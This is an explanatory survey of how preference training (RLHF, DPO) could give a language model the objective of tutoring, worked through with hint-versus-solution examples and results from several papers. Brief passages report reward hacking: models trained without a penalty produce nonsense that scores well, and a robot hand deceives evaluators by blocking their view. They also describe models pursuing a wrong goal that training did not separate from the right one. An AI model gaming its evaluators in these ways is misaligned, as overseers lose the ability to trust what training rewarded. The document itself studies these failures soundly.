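# Can preference data give a language model a specific objective, such as teaching?

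## Preference training and teaching as an objective

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first train a network to predict text, then adjust it towards the kind of reply that people want. The adjustment relies heavily on preference data, in which an evaluator has compared two or more replies to the same prompt and judged which is better. The evaluator can be a paid rater, a teacher, a student or another language model. "Better" has usually meant more helpful in a general way. Developers of tutoring software want it to mean that the reply helps a student learn, and it is an open question whether preference data can train a model to pursue this narrower aim.

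Suppose a student working on 3x + 5 = 20 writes that she got 25/3 and asks for the right answer. The model could subtract 5 from both sides, divide by 3 and give x = 5. Or it could point to the line where she added 5 to the right-hand side and ask what she could do to both sides to get rid of the "+ 5". A rater told to pick the more helpful reply has good reason to choose the full solution, since it is correct, complete and what she asked for. A teacher may well prefer the hint, because the student has a faulty rule for moving terms across an equals sign, and she can read a solution to this equation and still apply that rule to the next one.

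### Helpfulness and teaching

Early definitions of helpfulness tend to favor giving the user a full solution. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) describes a helpful assistant as one that attempts the task or answers the question "as concisely and efficiently as possible". *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, describes a helpful model as one that helps users solve their task. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) told crowdworkers to choose the more helpful and honest reply and mostly let them decide what those words meant.

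A crowdworker could still prefer the hint. Askell and colleagues also wanted the assistant to ask follow-up questions and redirect ill-informed requests, and a crowdworker free to use their own judgment might think about the student's exam next week. But the crowdworker is not the student and was not asked to consider the exam. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their own labelers could mistake what a user intended because they had not written the prompts.

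In *Pedagogical Alignment of Large Language Models*, Sonkar, Chaudhary and colleagues (2024) write that helpfulness "takes on a new meaning" in education. They call their aim pedagogical alignment, which means training models to guide students towards solutions instead of handing them over. The guidance should work as scaffolding, or help that lets learners take the next step themselves. That term comes from 1970s research on how adults help small children with tasks just beyond them. The opposite of scaffolding is answer leakage, where the tutor discloses the solution before the student has worked it out. Later researchers have blamed ordinary training for the leakage. *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) traces premature solutions to optimization for general-purpose helpfulness. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu,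 Macina and colleagues (2025) write that optimization for direct question-answering often undermines good teaching. Both papers use this explanation to motivate a new training method, so it is better read as a plausible premise than as a result.

Teaching sometimes requires giving the answer. LearnLab's *Assistance dilemma*, a page on instructional design, describes a problem that Koedinger and Aleven named: too much help can prevent lasting memories from forming, and too little can leave students floundering and frustrated. Even the tutoring prompt that Sonkar and colleagues used directs the tutor to provide a solution once a student has failed several times. So the better of the two replies to 3x + 5 = 20 depends on how many times the student has tried and how close she is to giving up. Some of that information may be in the conversation, but the rest is hidden context, meaning facts that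 affect the judgement but are missing from the data.

The teacher wants the student to be able to solve such equations alone later. That ability is the objective here, meaning the result that designers want replies to serve, and it can be tested. If the student fails 4x + 7 = 31 today and solves it without help tomorrow, that is a learning gain. If she can also solve 5x − 2 = 2x + 10, a kind of problem the tutor never helped her with, that is transfer. A teacher's preference for the hint is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the objective. It is in effect a prediction of how the student would do on those tests. Such predictions are much easier to collect than test results, and research on tutors reflects this. In *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) coded 88 studies of tutoring systems built on language models. Of these, 77 evaluated teaching quality, but only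 34 measured a later outcome for the learner or the task.

### From judgements to a trained model

Ouyang and colleagues used a method that became standard. The first step was supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which they trained GPT-3 to imitate example replies written by about 40 contractors, drawing on some 13,000 prompts. SFT can show a model what a good hint looks like, but it can't mark a full solution as worse than a hint.

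Comparisons supply that contrast. For each prompt in a second set of about 33,000, the contractors ranked between four and nine replies, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs. The team then trained a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and a reply and returns a single number. To get from choices to numbers, the method assumes a statistical model from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model. If r(a) and r(b) are the rewards of two replies, the probability that an evaluator prefers a is

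P(a beats b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

When two replies have equal rewards, the predicted probability that an evaluator prefers either one is one half. As the gap between the rewards widens, the probability of choosing the higher-reward reply approaches one. Training adjusts the reward model to make the evaluators' actual choices as probable as possible. The predictions depend only on the gap, so adding 10 to the reward of every reply to a prompt changes none of them. A reward model can therefore rank the hint above the solution without establishing how good either is.

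In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the language model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely. Together, the fitting of a reward model and the training against it make up reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. There is one restraint. The algorithm subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and maximizes

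expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model being trained gives reply y to prompt x, π_ref is the same probability for the starting model, and KL is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution differs from another. The number β sets how strongly the model is penalized for moving away from the starting model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that this penalty keeps the model near text on which the reward model is accurate and preserves some variety in its replies. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) report in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that, in earlier experiments, models trained without the penalty often learned to produce nonsense that scored well.

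The maximization has an exact solution:

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β).

The trained model is the starting model with each reply's probability reweighted by its reward. A reply that the starting model would almost never give needs a much higher reward than other replies to become likely, and a smaller β reduces the reward it needs.

Rafailov and colleagues turned this formula round. If the best model follows from the rewards, then the rewards follow from the best model: r(x,y) equals β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that is the same for every reply to the prompt. That term drops out as soon as one compares two replies. So one can put the language model's own probabilities into the Bradley-Terry formula and train on the pairs directly, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. This is direct preference optimization, or DPO. With w for the preferred reply and l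 for the other, it minimizes

L_DPO = −E[ log σ( β log(π(w|x)/π_ref(w|x)) − β log(π(l|x)/π_ref(l|x)) ) ].

Each training step raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the other, and the step is larger when the model's implicit rewards rank the pair in the wrong order. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that the penalty is still implicit in the comparison with π_ref. In the original tests, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as the older method at sentiment control, summarization and dialogue.

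Sonkar and colleagues print the formula without the log σ. This is probably a misprint, because they define σ directly beneath the formula and trained with a published software library. Taken literally, the printed version would be a different method. Its loss has no minimum, because as long as a majority of judgements favour one reply, widening the gap always lowers the loss.

### The hint and the solution in numbers

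Suppose the language model can give only two replies, the hint and the full solution, and 75 of 100 teachers prefer the hint. Under Bradley-Terry, σ(gap) = 0.75, so the reward gap is ln(0.75/0.25) = ln 3, or about 1.10. Suppose also that the starting model gives the hint 10% of the time, which is odds of 1 to 9. By the formula for the optimum, training multiplies those odds by exp(1.10/β), or 3 to the power 1/β. The last column of the table shows the same calculation for 100 general raters, 75 of whom prefer the full solution.

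| β | Factor by which the odds change | Hints after training, 75 of 100 prefer the hint | Hints after training, 75 of 100 prefer the solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 25% | 3.6% |
| 0.5 | 9 | 50% | 1.2% |
| 0.1 | 59,049 | 99.98% | 0.0002% |

At β = 1, the model gives the solution three times in four, even though three-quarters of the teachers prefer the hint. Raising the share of hints from 25% to 50% would add about 0.27 to the expected reward but about 0.42 to the penalty. At β = 0.1, the penalty has a tenth of the weight, and the model almost never gives the solution. Its responses then barely reflect the preference of the other 25 teachers, some of whom may have been thinking of a student who had already had three hints. This setting also amplifies narrower majorities. If only 60 of the 100 teachers had chosen the hint, the model would still give it 86.5% of the time. Sonkar and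 colleagues used β = 0.1 throughout their experiments.

DPO leads to the same result. Its loss starts at 0.693 per judgement because the model in training is still identical to the starting model. The loss reaches its minimum of 0.562 when the implicit rewards differ by ln 3.

All this describes an ideal end point. Real models choose among an enormous number of replies, and training stops after a limited number of steps. When each pair has only one judgement, the data for that pair look unanimous, and the best-fitting gap between the two replies is infinite. In practice, the model doesn't reach that extreme because one network has to serve many prompts and training ends early. Sonkar and colleagues note that DPO tends to overfit its preference data.

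Still, in the ideal case, the mathematics does not favour general helpfulness over teaching. The last two columns of the table come from the same formula and the same starting model, and differ only in who made the judgements. If preference training fails to give a model the objective of teaching, the fault must be in the judgements, in what the reward model learns from them, or in how the trained model behaves on prompts outside the training set.

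### Three senses of "encode"

Casper and colleagues sort the known problems of RLHF in much the same way, into problems with the feedback, the reward model and the trained model. The claim that preference data can encode an objective raises a question about each: whether the labels record the objective, whether the reward model learns it from them, and whether the trained model acts on it in new situations.

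Preference labels can fail to reflect the objective even when evaluators are careful. Casper and colleagues observe that reward models learn from human approval, which is not the same as human benefit. They cite an experiment in which a robot hand was meant to learn to grasp an object, but the evaluators saw only flat images. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, which looked the same to them as reaching for it. Evaluators of tutoring replies have a similar problem because they read the hint but never see the student's test. One remedy is to give evaluators written instructions on what good teaching requires, as Google's LearnLM developers did.

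The format of preference data also loses information about why a reply was chosen and how much better it was. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his book on RLHF, stresses that the chosen reply is only better than the alternatives shown. If both replies give away the answer and a teacher picks the politer one, the record looks the same as one in which a hint beat a solution. Lambert adds that developers often collect graded judgements, from slightly better to much better, and then reduce them to a win or loss before training.

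A reward model can learn the wrong objective even from perfect labels. If nearly every reply the teachers preferred ended in a question, a reward model that scored question marks would predict their choices very well, but it would also reward "Do you want the answer? It's 5. Okay?" According to Casper and colleagues, many different reward functions can fit the same comparisons even with unlimited data. Researchers usually check a reward model by measuring how often it predicts choices it has not seen. In the InstructGPT work, accuracy was 72.4% for labelers who had supplied the training data and 69.6% for labelers who had not, so the model had learned more than the quirks of a few individuals. Lambert calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy" in *Lecture 8* of his course on the subject. The check can't expose the question-mark rule if the unseen pairs follow the same pattern.

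DPO has the same difficulty, although it doesn't use a separate reward model. Researchers can still compute the implicit reward of any reply from the probabilities that the trained model and the reference model assign to it, and check whether that reward tracks good teaching or punctuation.

A tutoring model trained on algebra will also have to handle essays, chemistry, and students who claim that their teacher has allowed them to see the answer. InstructGPT's results give some reason to think it could. More than 96% of InstructGPT's training data was in English and very little of it concerned code, yet the model could follow instructions to summarize code and sometimes instructions in other languages. Ouyang and colleagues took this as a sign that it had generalized the notion of following instructions. Helping a student learn may not generalize as well, because it is harder to judge from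 the conversation. A reader can usually tell whether the model followed an instruction, but what the student learned shows up later and in other work.

### Behaviour and goals

After successful training, a model might give hints where it used to give solutions. This change in behaviour alone does not establish that the model now has the goal of teaching.

One reason is that the formula for the optimum specifies how probable each reply should be, but not how the model computes those probabilities. A large enough table of prompts and replies could satisfy the formula perfectly, and we wouldn't say that a table wants students to learn.

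The other reason is that several different aims would have produced the same hints during training. A model might choose replies for their effect on the student's later ability, follow a rule against stating final answers, or produce whatever evaluators tend to approve of. On an ordinary algebra prompt, all three aims lead to the same question about the "+ 5". Casper and colleagues point out that a model can learn to pursue the wrong goal competently even when every reward in training was correct, if the right and wrong goals were correlated in the training data.

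New cases can distinguish between the candidates. A student who has failed four times probably needs to see a worked step, but a model with a rule against giving answers will refuse to show her one. A teacher who asks for an answer key doesn't need a guiding question. If a tutor handles many such cases well, it is unlikely to be following one of the simple rules, although a more complicated rule could always be made to fit.

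On one respectable view in the philosophy of mind, having the goal of teaching is nothing more than reliably doing what helps students learn, including in circumstances the system's designers never foresaw. Showing that a tutor does this takes far more evidence than a count of its hints on problems like those in the training set. That count may be enough for a school whose students bring the same kinds of problem, but it is much less useful for predicting what the tutor will do with a student unlike any in the data.

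## Theory: what comparisons can and cannot say about an objective

Preference training can only give a model an objective that someone could, in principle, infer from the comparisons. If evaluators choose in the way the Bradley-Terry model assumes, enough varied comparisons determine the reward of every reply, up to a constant for each prompt. But evaluators may not choose that way, and the recovered reward may measure something other than the intended objective.

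### What comparisons can recover

Suppose teachers compare three replies to the student who got 25/3: a hint, a worked first step and the full solution. They choose the hint over the worked step three times in four, and the worked step over the solution two times in three. Under Bradley-Terry, these choices imply reward gaps of ln 3 and ln 2. The gaps add, so the hint's reward is ln 6, or about 1.79, higher than the solution's, and teachers who compare those two directly should choose the hint six times in seven. The rewards are then fixed except for a constant that can be added to all three without changing these predictions.

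Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove a general version. For each prompt and each pair of replies, there is some probability that one reply beats the other. Suppose some set of scores reproduces all these probabilities through the Bradley-Terry formula, and the reward model is flexible enough to represent those scores. Then, with unlimited data, standard training recovers the probabilities. The proof doesn't depend on what the evaluators care about, which could be brevity, politeness or the quality of a hint. So, in principle, a reward model can learn any objective that evaluators can see and judge in a reply from their comparisons.

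The guarantee covers only pairs that appear in the data. If teachers compare hints with hints and solutions with solutions, the rewards in each group can shift by their own arbitrary constant, so the labels don't determine whether a hint is better than a solution. Pukdee and colleagues measure how well a dataset's comparisons connect the replies a reward model will later have to rank. They trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them on general instruction-following, with another reward model supplying the correct answers. The two safety-focused datasets had the weakest links to the test, and models trained on them got 74% to 75% of the test pairs right. A model trained on the same kind of comparisons as the test got 82%. A tutoring reward model trained on ordinary chatbot comparisons could well have the same problem.

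The paper also shows that Bradley-Terry fits automatically if a developer draws preferred replies from one source and rejected replies from another, independently for each prompt. A reply's score is then the logarithm of how many times more likely the first source is to produce it than the second, so the score measures resemblance to the first source. If a tutoring dataset takes its preferred replies from a source that gives hints but also writes shorter sentences, the score will favor short sentences too. The result no longer applies if the developer makes each preferred reply by editing the rejected one, because the two are not independent, and Pukdee and colleagues warn that Bradley-Terry may be the wrong model for such pairs.

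Even when a reward model fits the comparisons perfectly, the size of the reward gap between two responses depends on how often raters disagree. If every teacher chooses the hint, the gap is infinite, whether they consider the hint vital or only slightly better.

### Order without size

In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) ask how much a model can learn from being told only which of two outputs is better. They model a language model as a fixed set of skills from pretraining, plus a router that assigns each query to a skill. Further training changes only the router. The router sorts queries into far fewer internal categories than there are possible queries, so it has to treat many different queries alike. They assume a labeller who never makes a mistake and compares the outputs of any two skills on any query, as often as the training algorithm requests.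 The aim of training is to make the replies as useful as possible on average.

One of their examples also applies to tutoring. In the tutoring version, which uses invented numbers, three students send messages that the model can't tell apart, so it has to choose one way of replying to all of them.

| Value of the reply | Full solution | Worked first step | Hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
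| Student 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Student 3 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 2.6 | 1 |

The worked step does the most good, but it is no student's favourite, and two out of three students prefer the solution to it, so ordinary RLHF picks the solution. If the worked step were worth only 0.1 to each student, every comparison would come out the same, but the solution would be the best choice. An algorithm that uses only the comparisons therefore can't distinguish the two cases.

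Zhao and colleagues' Theorem 3.3 generalizes this. For every pretrained model and every training algorithm, there is some objective on which the trained model falls short of the best reachable model by a factor that grows at least in proportion to √m, where m is the number of skills. Quadrupling the number of skills therefore doubles the guaranteed shortfall.

The proof fixes the rankings first and chooses the values only after the algorithm has returned a router. It divides the queries into k groups that any available router will mix together almost evenly. Queries in group 1 rank skill 1 first, those in group 2 rank skill 2 first, and so on, with the remaining skills always in the same order. Given all these rankings, the algorithm returns a router, which must use some skill in each category at most 1/k of the time. The proof then puts nearly all the value on that neglected skill for the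 queries that rank it first, and makes all the skills almost equally good for the other queries in the category. The rankings haven't changed, so the algorithm would still have returned the same router, but a router that used the neglected skills would have done far better. More comparisons can't help, because the algorithm already had all of them, and collecting them online, during training, doesn't help either.

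This loss occurs even with a single labeller who is always right, because the model has to use one way of replying for many queries. If it could distinguish every query, it would need only the top reply to each, and the order of preference would be enough. In tutoring, strength of preference therefore matters most for students who look alike in the conversation but need different things.

The theorem describes a worst case, in which an adversary picks the objective after seeing the trained model, and nobody chose teaching that way. But Zhao and colleagues also looked for a milder version of the problem in practice. For each of 50 maths and reasoning questions, they found two correct answers, only one of which backtracked to check or correct itself. Gemini 2.0 Pro, standing in for a human annotator, preferred the direct answer in a substantial majority of cases. Backtracking wastes time on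 most problems and prevents errors on a few, so it tends to lose when an annotator judges one correct answer at a time. A language model's choices are weak evidence about people's, but some good tutoring habits follow the same pattern. For example, asking a student to explain her reasoning will seem like a delay in most conversations but will uncover an important misconception in a few.

Comparisons could still convey the size of a difference if evaluators are less consistent when the difference is small. Bradley-Terry uses this inconsistency to get numbers out of choices. Zhao and colleagues reply that nobody can verify in practice that inconsistency depends on strength of preference in this way, and that a developer would have to know the exact relation in advance. They also show that some plausible relations don't help. Suppose an evaluator chooses reply a over reply b with probability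 u(a)/(u(a) + u(b)), where u is the value of a reply. Then values of 0.9 and 0.1 produce a 90% preference, and so do 0.009 and 0.001. A developer can infer the ratio of the values from these choices but not whether the difference is large enough to matter, and the guaranteed worst-case shortfall grows in proportion to m instead of √m.

The paper's preferred remedy is to collect some numerical information: evaluators could rate a small share of the replies, flag the especially bad ones or state how much better the winner is. The paper cites a voting rule that keeps the shortfall within a constant factor, however many skills there are, and the number of ratings it needs grows only with the square of log m. Developers who already collect graded judgements but reduce them to wins and losses are discarding this information. Another option is to tell evaluators to declare a tie unless one reply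 is clearly better, which suits tasks where replies mostly either succeed or fail. A third is to name the valuable habit in the instructions, which requires knowing beforehand what it is. Ratings, for their part, must track the real value of a reply. A teacher who marks a hint as "much better" is estimating how much the student will learn, and she may be better at ranking hints than at scoring them.

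### Students that the data cannot tell apart

Suppose that all students send the same message, and that 60% of them would score 1 point higher on a later test if given the full solution instead of the hint, while the other 40% would score 10 points higher if given the hint. Each evaluator has one student in mind and correctly picks the reply that would help that student more, so the solution wins 60% of the comparisons. Yet average scores would be 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 1 = 3.4 points higher if the tutor always gave the hint than if it always gave the solution.

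A reward model trained on these comparisons learns to score the solution higher by ln(60/40), about 0.41. Despite this modest gap, training with a small β can make the language model give the solution almost every time.

A better algorithm can't fix this. If the 10 points were 1, the solution would be the better choice on average, by 0.2 points, but the comparisons would still come out 60 to 40. An algorithm would get the same data in both cases, so its answer would be wrong in one of them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that no method can always recover the order of average values from comparisons with hidden context, however many comparisons it has. In their account, hidden context includes who is judging, what they know about the student, which instructions they were following, and even a passing lapse of judgement.

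Their example also comes from education. A company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its users, most of whom come from high-income families. These users would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less. Most users gain a little, but the students who needed the information lose a lot.

With only two replies, the reward model simply follows the majority. With more than two, Siththaranjan and colleagues show that it ranks them by Borda count, a voting rule from the eighteenth century. For m replies, the Borda count of reply a is

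BC(a) = (1/m) · Σ_b P(a beats b),

which is its average chance of beating a reply picked at random. The reason lies in how the fit works. When hidden context is present, there may be no set of scores that matches every pair. But if a reply wins more often overall than its score predicts, raising the score improves the fit, and if it wins less often, lowering the score does. At the best fit, each reply's predicted wins against the whole field equal its actual wins. A higher score means more predicted wins, so the order of the scores is the order of the overall win rates.

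The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs picked uniformly at random, a small penalty on extreme scores, and a reward model that can give each reply any score. Real reward models are networks that tend to give similar replies similar scores. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey of links between machine learning and voting theory, repeats a related caution from Dai and Fleisig that an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model can produce a vast range of related replies and changes as developers collect data.

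Borda count makes the result depend on which replies are compared. Suppose the 60/40 case has a third reply, a vaguer version of the hint. The 60% who favour the solution rank the good hint second and the vague one last. The other 40% rank the good hint first, the vague one second and the solution last. The solution still beats each hint 60 to 40, so it is the Condorcet winner, the option that beats every other one head to head. But the good hint beats the vague hint every time, so it wins 70% on average against its two rivals, while the solution wins 60%. The reward model now ranks the good hint first, even though every evaluator's preference between the good hint and the solution is unchanged.

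Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, extend the result to DPO and to datasets in which some replies appear more often than others. By their formula, the good hint ranks above the solution when the vague hint makes up more than a fifth of the sampled replies and the other two are equally common. They also estimated how much each political group valued each answer to 1,519 questions from Pew opinion surveys, then tested whether changing only how often each answer appeared in comparisons could change the Borda ranking. It could for 306 of the questions, including 136 where the top answer changed.

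Borda count also rewards tactical voting, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. The evaluators who favour the solution could return it to first place by claiming to prefer the vague hint to the good one.

The 60/40 split assumes that evaluators always choose the response they prefer. If they choose with Bradley-Terry noise, as Shirali and colleagues usually assume, those who prefer the solution by 1 point choose it only 73% of the time, while those who prefer the hint by 10 points almost always choose the hint. The solution's share falls to about 44%, and the hint wins. Noisy choices therefore partly reflect how strong preferences are, but not reliably. If the first group preferred the solution by 3 points instead of 1, the solution would win 57% of the comparisons, though the hint would still be better by 2.2 points on average. Shirali and colleagues prove that, in general, the average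 can't be recovered from anonymous comparisons, even with this kind of noise.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that ordinary reward learning orders replies by average value if hidden context acts like independent noise with the same distribution for every reply. Such noise is symmetric when two replies are compared. The 60/40 case is lopsided, because many students gain a little from one reply and fewer gain a lot from the other. Teaching is likely to produce similar cases, since a student with a deep misconception has much more to gain from the right question than a student who made a slip.

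#### Modelling groups and stating the context

One response to these problems is to record who made each judgement. Shirali and colleagues show that linking two judgements by the same person is enough to estimate how much people differ and to partially correct DPO. If every group of evaluators labels every pair, a version of DPO can find the best average policy, but it learns only from pairs on which all groups agree. They prove that, with more than three groups, every direct method of this type that finds the right policy must discard the disagreements, which in a tutoring dataset would be the most interesting pairs. They suggest training one reward model per group, averaging the rewards, and using the average to relabel the data.

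Their test on a language model used simulated groups that preferred long, short or medium-length text. Accounting for the groups raised a reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9%. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger gain from separate reward models, from 46.9% to 67.9% accuracy. The size of that gain means little, because the study had 60 simulated raters and 971 comparisons, and its baseline did worse than chance.

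Other methods try to work without group labels. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* describes reward models that infer a hidden user type and adjust the reward to it. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) treats each group's preferences as a separate objective and looks for models that can't improve for one group without getting worse for another. Siththaranjan and colleagues have the reward model predict a spread of scores for each reply instead of a single number. They tested this on data in which half the judgements concerned helpfulness and half harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. The text explained 89% and 77% of the variation in scores for the two halves separately, and 53% for the mixture. A developer could use the same measure to find hints whose value depends on something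 missing from the record.

Separating evaluators into groups only partly solves the 60/40 problem. It shows that 40% of evaluators favour the hint, but not that the hint is worth 10 points to those students. Under Bradley-Terry noise, someone with a 10-point preference chooses the other option about once in 22,000 comparisons, so no realistic dataset could distinguish that preference from a 15-point one. Developers would still need ratings or test scores to measure its size.

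Stating the context in the prompt avoids the trade-off. If the prompt includes the fact that a student has a deep misconception, or that she has already failed four times, that fact is no longer hidden. The reward model can then learn a separate ranking for each kind of student, without information about the size of either preference. This follows from the definition of hidden context, and Google applied the idea in part when it gave LearnLM's evaluators written teaching instructions. It works only to the extent that someone knows the relevant fact, the evaluator acts on it, and the tutor also receives it when working with a real student. An instruction to guide students towards the answer describes what the teacher wants, but gives the tutor no information about how close a particular student is to giving up.

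These methods require a choice about how much weight each group gets, and data alone cannot determine it. Shirali and colleagues take the average across groups as the natural target, but they call the weighting a social and policy question. A school that wants every student to pass might accept a lower average. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences can be dangerous, which is a good reason not to treat every strong rating as a large benefit.

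### Differences that evaluators miss

The evaluators in the 60/40 case could all tell which reply was better for the student they had in mind, but a hurried rater might not be able to. For example, a student solving 3x + 5 = 20 might move the 5 to the other side without changing its sign. Raters then compare two hints, "Move the 5 to the other side" and "What could you do to both sides to get rid of the + 5?" Both are short, polite and correct, but the first could lead her to repeat the mistake. Raters who don't work out her error might split evenly, and the Bradley-Terry model would then give the hints equal scores.

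Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, gives this problem a mathematical form. The log-odds that an evaluator chooses one reply over another are

log-odds = d + a · Δ,

where Δ is the difference in value that the evaluator would see after careful thought, a is the attention that the comparison gets, and d is the pull of such things as order and format. The formula takes its motivation from the economic theory of rational inattention, in which people ration the effort of gathering information. Xing assumes it as a simplified model and does not derive it in full. An even split can mean that Δ is near zero or that a is, and the labels look the same either way.

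If every comparison gets the same attention and d is zero, all the rewards shrink by the same factor, which does no harm. Uneven attention is worse. Xing uses a test based on the fact that reward gaps add up. Scores can fit all the comparisons only if the log-odds around every closed loop of replies sum to zero. In the example with the hint, the worked step and the solution, the first two comparisons implied that teachers would choose the hint over the solution 86% of the time. If they chose it only 60% of the time, the loop would be off by ln 4, or about 1.39, and no set of scores would fit.

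A developer can fit a Bradley-Terry model even when no scores fit the preferences exactly. Pukdee and colleagues prove that training then converges to the closest Bradley-Terry model, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often. In a simulation, they altered a set of preferences so that no scores could fit them. With 131,072 comparisons, the average error in the predicted probabilities was still 6.6 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for preferences that scores could fit.

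The best-fitting model can rank replies wrongly even when the majority is right about every pair. Xing's example has three items, A, B and C, with true values of 2, 1 and 0. In tutoring, A could be a question aimed at the student's misconception, B a general hint, and C the same hint with an arithmetic slip. The slip is easy to spot, so B beats C 88% of the time. A takes a different approach that is harder to compare with the others, so it wins only 60% of the time against each. The fitted model puts B first because its easy wins over C raise its Borda count, the share of all its comparisons that it wins, to 64%, above A's 60%.

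Xing also proves that comparisons alone can't separate value, attention and the pull of format. If d can differ from pair to pair, the same choices are compatible with any set of true values, so a larger reward model or more labels of the same kind won't identify the true ones. Even in the simplest case, where d is zero and attention is known, the minimum number of labels needed to tell which of two replies is better grows as 1/a² when attention is low, so a tenth of the attention requires about a hundred times as many labels.

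To see whether real preferences contain such loops, Xing analysed votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare replies from two language models and choose the better one. Removing ties and rarely compared models left 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes. Loops accounted for 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds. If a single set of scores fit perfectly, random voting error alone would have produced about 2.5%, and it produced 4.2% or more in fewer than 1% of simulations. So no single scale of quality fits these votes exactly, though one comes close. The result weakens when ties count as half a win for each side (p = 0.06). Xing also acknowledges that the result doesn't isolate inattention as the cause, because the votes pool many people and prompts, and mixed preferences can also produce loops.

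Some researchers give up the single score. Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, train a model directly on how strongly people prefer each reply to each other reply, which allows for loops. They show that when the loops are small, their method stays close to a form of RLHF, so the choice between them may matter little for data like the Arena votes. If the loops come from inattention, a model trained this way preserves the evaluators' oversights along with their values.

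Xing suggests recording how long evaluators take to choose. In an experiment where 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle, a single choice revealed almost nothing about how large the difference was. Response times revealed a little more, falling from 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close to 1.4 seconds at the largest difference. Response times are harder to interpret for tutoring replies, since a rater may be slow simply because the reply is long. Directly increasing raters' attention seems more promising. A rater who has to identify the student's error before choosing between two hints is more likely to notice that one of them repeats the error.

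### What remains open for tutoring data

These theorems show what can go wrong with comparisons, but how often it does in tutoring depends on facts the theorems take as given, such as how many students gain a lot from a hint and how much a tutor can tell about a student from her writing. Raters may also disagree about a hint because they picture different students, hold different views of teaching, or, in some cases, read it carelessly. Each cause needs a different remedy, and vote counts alone don't distinguish them. Studies of agreement among teachers are more useful if they also record the teachers' reasons.

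Tutors can ask students questions, an advantage that the theory mostly leaves out. Asking "What have you tried so far?" can bring hidden context into the conversation, so the tutor no longer needs one reply that suits everybody. But comparisons may undervalue that question if it is a sensible second choice for most students and the favourite of few. Evaluators who see only the next message have little reason to pick it, though they might if they saw the rest of the conversation.

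A developer can easily check for loops by having many teachers judge every pair among three or more replies to the same prompt. One judgement per pair is too few to detect them reliably. Finding no loops would be only partly reassuring, because teachers who share a mistaken belief about what helps students learn can still make perfectly consistent choices. The scores will fit those choices and the reward model will predict new ones well, but the tutor will learn the mistake. Detecting this error requires results from students.

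## Experiments with preference pairs built to favour teaching

Teachers' comparisons of replies are slow and expensive to collect, so several research groups have had language models write the replies and used a rule to choose the preferred one in each pair. These pairs can't show what teachers want, but because the rule is explicit, anyone can check what the labels record and then test how much of it the trained model has learned.

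### Two tutors that disagree

Sonkar and colleagues began with a prompt that makes GPT-4 fill in three codes before each tutoring message. One records its evaluation of the student's last answer (wrong, partly right and so on), another records the action it will take, such as offering a hint or giving the solution, and the last records whether the current subproblem is finished. GPT-4 wrote both sides of 1,738 conversations on topics from biology textbooks. The researchers fine-tuned smaller models on 600 of these conversations to imitate the GPT-4 tutor, and set aside another 600, containing 4,921 tutor turns, for preference training.

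In the preference stage, the fine-tuned tutor and GPT-4 each replied to the same conversation. If any of their three codes differed, GPT-4's reply was labelled preferred and the smaller model's rejected. Nobody compared the messages themselves, so if the smaller model offered a hint where GPT-4 gave the solution, the solution would be preferred. The labels therefore record Sonkar and colleagues' assumption that GPT-4 was the better teacher. This is close to the case that Pukdee and colleagues analysed, where one source supplies every preferred reply and the learned score measures resemblance to that source.

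After DPO, the average accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on the three codes rose from 64% to 77%, and that of Mistral-7B from 65% to 74%. A third model, Zephyr, rose from 23% to 73%, but this mainly reflects how badly imitation had worked on it. Accuracy means agreement with GPT-4's codes in 450 more conversations of the same kind. No student took part. The score also doesn't cover the message that follows the codes, so a tutor could enter the code for a hint and then give away the answer without lowering its score.

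The comparison with imitation isn't quite fair either. After the supervised training, the DPO models also learned from GPT-4's turns in another 600 conversations. A fairer comparison would use a model trained to imitate GPT-4 on all 1,200 conversations, but Sonkar and colleagues report no such model. Their best evidence for preference training comes from long conversations. The Llama model trained only by imitation agreed with GPT-4 75% of the time at first and 60% by the eighth round, while the preference-trained versions stayed at about 75%.

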